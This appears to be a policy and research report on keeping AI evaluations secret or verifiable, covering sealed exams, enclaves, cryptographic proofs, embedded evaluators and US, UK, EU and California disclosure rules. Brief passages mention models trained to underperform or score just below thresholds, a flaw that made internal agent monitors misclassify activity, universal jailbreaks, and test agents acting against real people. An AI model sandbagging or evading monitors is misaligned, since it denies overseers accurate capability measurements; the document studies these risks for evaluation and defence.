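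The simulation measures the gap between a benchmark's published score and customers' satisfaction, which depends on the model's true ability in the areas those customers need. When all the benchmarks were private instead of public, this gap shrank on 10 of the 13 and grew on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In these runs, language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator. When simple rules made them instead, the gap shrank on nine.

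The clinical benchmark shows why the result can go either way. It mainly tests knowledge, but the simulated developers put more effort into reasoning because most of the benchmarks reward it. The private version gives somewhat less weight to knowledge and more to reasoning, so scores rise even though the models are no more useful to customers who need medical knowledge.

Dave and colleagues built this shift in weights into the simulation. When they made the benchmarks private without changing the weights, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap grew in 40–70% of runs. They also reproduced the direction of all 13 changes by scoring the models from the end of a run with both sets of weights. The same calculation with the models' starting abilities gave the wrong direction for three of them, so the developers' choices during the run also mattered.

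A simulation can show that a result follows from certain assumptions and which of them it depends on. Dave and colleagues did not test whether real hidden benchmarks shift the weights in this way. They call the simulation a hypothesis generator, and it leaves out the internal tests that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release. The hypothesis is still useful because experts with access to the whole test could check it by labeling each question with the skill it requires and comparing the public and hidden parts.

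### Sealed exams

A held-out set gets less secure each time someone uses it. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose using each test once and then publishing it, as the International Mathematical Olympiad does with its problems.

The organizers would first publish the rules, including the time and computing limits and the scoring method. They would ask outside experts for tasks, and a small committee would choose among them in secret. Developers would not even know what types of task to expect. The committee would put the tasks in an encrypted archive and publish its hash, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the contents. Developers would commit to a fixed version of their model before the organizers ran any tasks. The organizers would then run every model with the same software and publish the scores first and the tasks and code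 later.

Since the developer must commit to one model before seeing its score, it can't test many versions and submit the one that happened to score best, as some developers did on Chatbot Arena. Publication also lets outsiders find errors in the test that could change the result. Cruz and Aji cite the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B made the same number of errors. On a corrected version, Llama made eight times as many as Claude.

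Nobody has run the proposed exam yet. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that the organizers might struggle to find good tasks, and that a small number of tasks could favor some models by chance. The organizers could control a model completely only if the developer gave them the weights. If the model ran on the developer's servers, they could not be sure that the same model answered every question.

The format would need changes. Using the same software for every model makes a ranking fair, but a test for dangerous capabilities should measure the best each model can do, which may take different tools and prompts. An annual exam would also come too late for many release decisions. And a developer could still submit a model trained to fail at hacking in general.

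Some AI competitions already prevent leaks by using questions whose answers nobody has when the entries are submitted. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the contest platform Kaggle, gives several examples. In the Konwinski Prize, the organizers froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software problems that people had reported in the meantime. Another contest asked 1,625 teams to predict protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined. The disadvantage is the wait, since a developer can't easily hold back a finished model for three months while suitable questions accumulate.

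### The cost of replacing questions

Evaluators can also replace questions continually and test models whenever they need to. LiveBench takes its questions from recent news and research papers, keeping the newest questions private and releasing older ones. Sculley and colleagues point out that this costs more to maintain than a fixed test, and that many fields have no steady supply of fresh material. They also consider a question compromised once its source is online or anyone has sent it to a model over the internet, so even LiveBench's newest questions may count as compromised.

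Replacing questions is affordable when they are cheap, like the multiple-choice questions in the WMDP benchmark, which cost about $50 each. It is much more expensive when each task takes an expert weeks to build. If a hacking test has 40 tasks and each takes three weeks to write and check, the whole test takes 120 weeks of expert work, or about two and a half years for one person.

A sealed exam would use up all 40 tasks at once. If ten models took it together, the work would come to 12 weeks per model, but a developer that needed a new sealed exam for one model would have to pay for all 120 weeks. Replacing ten tasks a year would take only 30 weeks of work, but each task would stay in use for about four years and so have much more time to leak. Replacing all 40 every year would take as much work as an annual exam, though the evaluator could test models at any time.

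New tasks may also be harder than the ones they replace, which could make a new model look safe when only the test has changed. The evaluator can check for this by running older models on the new tasks and by keeping some old tasks in the test for comparison. Both checks make replacement more expensive, and the second requires the old tasks to stay secret.

This problem is partly solved for software because people keep disclosing new flaws, and evaluators can use them, as OpenAI did with Astra. Someone still has to build a working task around each flaw, but they don't have to invent the flaw.

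### Questions that are too dangerous to publish later

Publishing a test after use doesn't suit hazardous questions, because the information in them may still be dangerous. For tasks that affect security, Cruz and Aji suggest delaying publication, removing the parts that an attacker could use, or coordinating with whoever can fix the problem. This can work for software flaws, which people can patch, but a question about making a biological virus more dangerous may never be safe to publish.

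The organizers of a biology exam could still freeze the models, keep the tasks secret until the run and publish a hash of the archive. A government institute that reviewed the questions years later could use the hash to confirm that the models had answered those same questions. But the hash wouldn't show whether the answer key was right or the questions were relevant. The organizers could publish a redacted example and the kind of detail that STREAM recommends, but outsiders would have to rely on a few trusted reviewers to check the actual questions.

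## Testing without either side revealing its secrets

Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so an outside evaluator has to send the test questions to the developer. The developer could instead give the evaluator a copy of the weights, but the weights represent a huge investment, and anyone who obtained them could use the model without safeguards.

Evaluators usually rely on contracts and on developers' promises not to log prompts. They can't check whether a developer keeps such a promise, and a prompt may still end up in training data by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of research papers that tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The survey found that in 42% of the papers, the researchers used services whose terms didn't rule out training on users' input, and so may have leaked about 4.7 million test samples from 263 benchmarks to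 OpenAI. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them.

### A computer that neither side can look into

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the developer was not supposed to see the questions and the evaluators did not get the model's weights. The team came from Google, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), MLCommons, Singapore's AI safety institute and OpenMined, which makes the privacy software the test used.

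In one design, both sides send their secrets to a secure enclave, a protected environment that keeps even the computer's owner from reading the data inside. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.

An enclave gives no protection if it runs a program that copies the questions to the developer. Each side therefore has to use attestation to check which software is running before it sends anything. The enclave computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the hashes with a key that only a genuine chip has. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the software and check that the hashes match.

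This would be enough for two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could both read a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances. Testing a model is harder because the code is often secret too. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only an approved list of basic operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave.

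The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer collects the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator collects the questions and the scoring code.
2. One of them rents a computer and starts the enclave. The only special power this brings is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hashes and checks them.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or test for the other to practice with.
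5. Each side uploads its real material over an encrypted connection, with the secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the visible part of the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

### What the Gemini trial left to trust

The team tried this on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with questions from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. The questions, which had been held in reserve and never processed by any model, covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its staff judge them. Singapore's institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

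Trask and colleagues report no scores and don't say how many questions they used, so the trial shows only that the procedure can work with a commercial model. The trial still goes further than a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, the UK's AISI and Anthropic, which used the old GPT-2 model and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but this figure comes from the chipmaker Nvidia, not from the trial. They say the main obstacle is the human work of legal agreements and code review.

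They also acknowledge gaps in the protection. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only public operations would have taken too much engineering, so some proprietary code was neither inspected nor covered by the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders can't exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

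These gaps matter because the evaluators in this trial wanted to keep their questions from Google, which also provided the cloud, verified the enclave and supplied code that the evaluators couldn't read. An enclave is meant to protect its users as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker don't collude against them. The arrangement probably protected the questions well against an accidental leak, but less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would help, although the evaluators still couldn't read Google's code.

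### Encrypted computing and proofs of scores

TRUCE, an open-source system from Microsoft Research India, can also run tests in an enclave. Its other method, secure multi-party computation, doesn't depend on trusting a chip. The developer and the evaluator each keep their data on their own machine, and the machines compute the result by exchanging messages that look random. Neither side learns anything else unless it can break the encryption. However, both sides must know the model's architecture, and the fastest versions assume that both follow the protocol.

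In tests of four models, Rajore and colleagues found that an enclave added 1% to 18% to the running time. Multi-party computation was far slower. A 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 took about 0.05 seconds per question on an ordinary machine and 12.3 seconds with multi-party computation. At that rate, the full test of 5,153 questions would take about 17.6 hours instead of less than five minutes, and the machines would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data.

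Readers also can't tell whether a developer really got the score it published. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The developer converts the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions and runs the model on a public test. For each output, the developer produces a proof that it came from a model whose weights have a particular hash. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the weights, though the proofs reveal the model's general architecture.

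These proofs can also help catch a developer that tests one model and releases another. A user who is suspicious of an answer can ask for proof that it came from a model with the same hash as the tested one. Trask and colleagues don't describe a comparable way to check that the weights in the enclave match the released model's.

The proofs take a lot of time and storage to produce. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key, and a separate proof is required for every token the model writes. South and colleagues call their system "extremely slow" and say that it can't yet handle leading models.

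| Method | Hidden from the developer | Hidden from the evaluator | What it proves | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Questions and parts of the scoring code | Weights and parts of the model's code | Which software the enclave loaded | 1–18% more time in TRUCE's tests |
| Multi-party computation | Questions | Weights, but not the architecture | That the score is right, if both sides follow the protocol | About 230 times as long for Llama 2 |
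| Zero-knowledge proof | Nothing, since the developer runs the test | Weights, but not the general architecture | That a model with a given hash produced the outputs | About 46 minutes per token for a toy model |

### Long tasks with tools

None of the three papers tested its method on an agent that works with tools for hours. Zero-knowledge proofs are far too slow for that for now. At 46 minutes per token, proving one of AISI's 100-million-token hacking attempts would take nearly 9,000 years of computing time, even with the toy model. Multi-party computation would also be impractical if it slowed a leading model as much as it slowed Llama 2.

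An enclave is more promising because it barely slows the model, but an agent needs an environment to act in. An evaluator might fit a small simulated network into the enclave. A test on the live internet would break the rule that the code can't send data out. Leading models also need many chips, whereas the Gemini trial used one. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of computers.

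Elicitation would also be harder. A skilled evaluator studies what an agent did, changes its tools and tries again. If both sides must approve every change to the code, the evaluator will make fewer attempts and may underestimate the model's capabilities.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make tests of hacking ability safer. If a model altered its own weights or the test software, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the enclave computes its hashes as the software loads, so it would presumably have to repeat the check during the run to detect a change.

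### Giving outside evaluators deeper access

A developer can instead trust a few outsiders with its secrets, and the public can then rely on what they report. The January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues describes three levels of access for evaluators. The middle level lets them see some of the model's internal data, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. The paper suggests the lowest level for minor updates, the middle one for large jumps in ability, and the highest for cases such as a release that depends on the result. It matches the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it precisely.

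Deeper access should reduce false certification, because evaluators can look for abilities that don't show up in a model's answers. More time would also help. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The developer takes on some risk in return, because an evaluator could work out a model's size from its output probabilities, misuse a version without safeguards, or have the developer's secrets stolen. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

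In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, as inspectors do in banks and nuclear plants. They argue that this can be more secure than remote testing, because evaluators can use company laptops and sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building.

METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could make a system misclassify the agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send questions to a model would probably not have found it.

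However, embedded evaluators can't easily keep their own secrets from the developer. If they run a secret test on a company laptop and the company logs their activity, the company can read the test. The proposal is also mainly about how developers use and monitor AI internally, so it complements dangerous-capability tests.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too.

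Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the researchers received company laptops, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

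Anthropic places other evaluators in two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

In a separate investigation from August to October, METR studied internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

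Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. This is the same kind of information hazard that elicitation methods pose, but it also gives a company a convenient reason to withhold evidence.

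METR could still criticize Anthropic. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes METR's finding that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had also said that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey. METR accepts donations but no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free computing to run them.

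OpenAI announced its program on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for four organizations:

| Organization | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
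| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are stricter than METR's with Anthropic. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

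Critics say this is not the access Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff some of the assessors speak to. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of another safety group points out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

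The criticism seems fair when OpenAI is measured against Altman's promise and Anthropic's arrangement. But OpenAI has let outsiders look for serious flaws. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Checking the secret test itself

An enclave can guarantee that both sides used the agreed grader, but the grader may still reject correct answers. Double-blind testing also removes the developer as a possible reviewer, because a developer that never sees the questions can't object to a bad one. OpenAI found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because it could read the problems and their tests.

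Rajore and colleagues suggest having an auditor check a random sample of the test's questions. If only 95% of a large test's questions are sound, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones all pass is about 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so a clean sample of that size is good evidence that more than 95% are sound. Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath. In a test with that many errors, six random questions would have a 96% chance of including a bad one. The auditor still has to recognize the error, which can be difficult in research-level mathematics or virology.

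A dishonest owner might show the auditor only good questions. To prevent this, the owner first makes a cryptographic commitment to every question, which works like putting it in a locked box. The owner can't change what is inside, and the auditor chooses which boxes to open. An enclave can later check that the evaluator is using the same questions.

Sampling works less well for small tests. If two of 40 hacking tasks are broken, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 24% chance of missing both. The auditor could avoid this risk by checking all 40, but would then see the entire secret test.

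An auditor who samples a test's questions can't tell what the test leaves out. South and colleagues suggest that the test's owner could prove facts about a hidden dataset without revealing it. For example, the owner could prove that 30 questions are labeled "self-replication". But an expert would still have to judge whether those questions cover the important routes to self-replication.

Transluce's work at OpenAI comes closer to that kind of review because it examines both the quality and the coverage of the company's tests. But it deals with alignment tests rather than tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI selects the models and researchers that Transluce can consult. The two organizations plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would also examine how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

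## How governments divide the public from the secret

Unlike companies and nonprofits, governments can classify a test, which makes leaking it a crime, and can pass laws requiring developers to disclose what they found. In 2026 the US government kept most of its new testing process from the public, while the UK continued to publish results. The EU and California leave most of the testing to developers and regulate what they must report.

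### The US order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for assessing models' advanced hacking abilities. They also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can submit models for review. The benchmarking process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials.

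A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under the order's wording, the period ends when the first outside partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as ending at public release, which comes later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

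The order requires less secrecy than the administration later chose. It calls for classified benchmarking and for confidentiality and nondisclosure rules to protect models that developers hand over. It doesn't classify the framework, and it provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The benchmarks also cover only hacking, so even a perfect set would leave out biological weapons and most of what a model needs to replicate itself.

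### The halt to CAISI's reports

Before the order, CAISI was the main federal body that tested models and told the public about the results. Since June 2025, its duties had included leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, so CAISI could test in secret and still report some findings publicly.

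About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. The report, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites people familiar with the matter. They named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials and said the White House had made CAISI remove its May announcement. A copy of the announcement survives on a press-release service. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying on the record that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

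The evidence about who gave the instruction, and why, therefore comes from unnamed sources. It is easier to check that the reports stopped. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had started asking why. By then the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that someone had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

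CAISSI still publishes advice on how to test. On 24 November, NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISSI, invited comments on the center's draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI, and uplift is the extra help a person gets from a model. The guide may help other evaluators design better tests, but it does not replace results on particular models.

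### A framework that is unclassified but not public

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. According to The Next Web, the official said the framework was unclassified, but that this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The benchmarks and the threshold are classified.

Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft met officials in Washington the next day. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the document under discussion as a draft, so it is unclear how final the text was. Only companies that might take part would learn the details.

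Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* mentions reports that the framework excludes open models. If those reports are right, a developer could publish the weights of a model very good at hacking without being subject to this review. Outsiders could test the model themselves, but only once attackers could download it too.

The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive".

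The nonprofit Protect Democracy has tried to obtain the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated 7 August, asked first for the complete framework. The group sued on 1 September, and its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group also wants the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. TechRadar reports that the group asked the court to stop agencies from withholding unclassified records, so it could win without exposing the benchmarks.

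The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office later refused to produce key documents. The office explained its position in a letter that Protect Democracy had received by early November.

### Reasons for withholding each part

The administration hasn't publicly given a separate reason for withholding each part of the review. Campus Technology gives the usual argument for hiding the tasks, which is that attackers could use them to assess or improve their own hacking systems. Most of the other reasons in the table are inferences about what a defender of secrecy could say.

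| Part | What the public has | Possible security reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, answer keys and graders | Nothing | Attackers could practice on them, and developers could train models on them |
| Threshold | Nothing | It might reveal which attacks the government can't stop |
| Definition of a covered model | Only that it depends on hacking ability | It might reveal the threshold |
| Framework | The outline in the order | Details of who handles unreleased models might help a thief |
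| Results | Whatever a company chooses to reveal | They might point attackers to a capable model or an unfixed weakness |
| Participation | Whatever a company chooses to reveal | It might reveal when a company plans to release a model |

Critics of the framework mostly accept secrecy for the tasks. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, agrees that the government should withhold details that could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack. He wants specific restrictions for those details, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. If these stay secret, people may suspect favoritism when a model passes and political punishment when it fails.

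Londoño's distinction works well for the threshold if the government separates the threshold's wording from the exact score. OpenAI published the wording of its Critical threshold, which would hardly help anyone attack a network. A score may be more sensitive, but it means little to a reader who can't see the tasks. Keeping the threshold from the public doesn't address the strongest reason to hide it, which is that a developer might train a model to score just below it. Only developers could do that, and officials can share the threshold with them.

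The definition of a covered model determines which models the government asks to see. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Experts with security clearances could check the tasks for broken graders, but the order does not require anyone outside the government to do so.

Law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified US threshold with the EU's public criteria for classifying AI by risk. For example, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Training compute is a crude guide to hacking ability, but publishing the cutoff reveals nothing about any test. The US could use a public rule to decide which models to review and still test them with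 classified tasks.

The reasons for hiding results are strongest before release, when a developer may still be fixing a weakness. Semafor partly defends the administration along these lines, arguing that the framework is really meant to give the government a head start on new models, which could be valuable for attack and defense. This is a good reason to withhold results for some weeks, but a weaker one to withhold them permanently. Semafor adds that testing is so immature that there is little to hide yet. If so, the government has more to gain from outside criticism of its methods.

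According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say whether a company took part. The case for hiding participation is weak, since Altman himself disclosed that OpenAI took part. If a company doesn't mention a review of a new model, customers can't tell whether the model did well, did badly or was never reviewed. Companies can also announce only the reviews that went well, much as developers on Chatbot Arena could publish only their best ratings.

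The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Its representative Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. That interpretation matters because the review may be less voluntary than it sounds. The Brennan Center notes that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The classified testing could not have begun by then. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would want to know what officials think they can do if it refuses, and publishing that explanation would not help a hacker.

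According to Campus Technology, five Democratic senators asked the administration in August which agencies would make decisions, whether independent experts would be involved and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer, with any sensitive information in a classified annex.

### DualChem

In October 2026, Scale AI announced DualChem, a chemistry benchmark made with CAISSI that separates public information from secret questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a set of 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesizing chemicals. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale AI thought that existing tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, so it used realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a harmful purpose.

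Scale AI tested about 30 leading models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, each of those scores has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. Models usually answered questions even when they recognized them as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

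The public can therefore learn the test's size, its subjects, how the team made it and the overall results, but not the questions, which are held out. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, explained that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test instead of the skill. His reason is contamination, but a collection of dangerous chemistry questions with expert answers could also be an information hazard. NIST seems to take a similar approach with a general testing platform it announced in July. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it will grade models on exclusive data.

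DualChem's questions may already be less secret than Fenkell's explanation suggests. Some of the 30 models probably run only on their developers' servers, where the developers may have logged the questions.

The accuracy scores also don't measure how much a model helps a novice, which the team said it wanted to study. That would require comparing novices with and without the model, as in the biology trial described earlier.

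The benchmark came from a joint research agreement that Scale AI and the center announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject. A private partner could still publish results from its joint work with the center, whatever officials told the center in June.

### What the UK publishes

The UK's AISI publishes much more about its hacking tests than the US government now does. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, AISI gave the token budget, the number of attempts and the average number of steps completed, and acknowledged that the test had no active defenders. These details let readers judge how much the result proved, but anyone who wanted to train a model on the test would still have had to build a similar network.

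AISI also reports on trends across many models. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the first Frontier AI Trends Report and promises more. According to the report, AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. The press release doesn't describe the technique. It also discloses that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, which might encourage an attacker but wouldn't tell them how to do it.

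AISI publishes some information that reflects badly on its own work. In 2026, it disclosed that agents in its hacking tests had taken action against real people and organizations, and that it had unintentionally made one of its tasks impossible.

But AISI chooses what to publish, and the press release doesn't explain how it decides which tasks or findings to hold back. Readers therefore can't rule out that AISI has omitted important results, and without the tasks they can't check its graders for mistakes. They can still check whether AISI's conclusions follow from the evidence it reports.

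### Disclosure rules in the EU and California

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the chapter on safety and security must send a report on each of its most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report includes test results and, where the AI Office needs them to understand those results, random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

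The public gets much less than the regulator. Under Measure 10.2, a developer publishes a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary covers the results and the safeguards in general terms, and the developer can remove anything that would undermine those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Outsiders therefore depend on the regulator to notice a bad test, because it can examine evidence they never see.

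Unlike the US order and California's law, the EU's code also requires developers to look for dangers they haven't listed. Under Measure 3.2, their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, the limits of a model's abilities and emergent properties. This makes developers less dependent on their original list of threats. The measure also allows proxy evaluations for classified material, so a developer without access to state secrets can test related knowledge instead.

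California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, emphasizes publication more. A developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to run any particular test or publish their test questions, so a developer could comply while relying on a weak test.

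SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The trade secret exception is broad enough that a company could use it to hide embarrassing evidence, but readers at least learn that something is missing and why. The US government could apply the same rule to its framework by publishing the text with sensitive passages blacked out.

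### What the comparison can show

The comparison can't show which approach prevents more harm, because nobody appears to have checked any of these governments' tests, or the tests they require of developers, against harm that models later caused. Such a check would be difficult even with complete records, because severe harms are rare, and if a test leads a developer to delay a dangerous model, there may be no harm to compare with the result.

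CAISI published its assessments before June 2026 and then stopped. If attacks became more common, it would be very hard to tell whether the lack of public reports had contributed, because in the same year models became much better at hacking and the center lost two directors.

The approaches differ in how much outsiders could learn if a tested model later caused a disaster. In the UK, outsiders could compare what the model did with any score AISI had published. In the EU, the AI Office would have the developer's report, and in California the developer should still have the unredacted documents. In the US, outsiders might first have to find out whether the model had been reviewed.

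The US government could make a later investigation easier without revealing its tests now. As in the proposal for sealed exams, it could publish hashes of the benchmark, the threshold and each result, adding random characters before hashing so that nobody could guess a short entry from its hash. Years later, an investigator with a security clearance could check that nobody had changed the originals.
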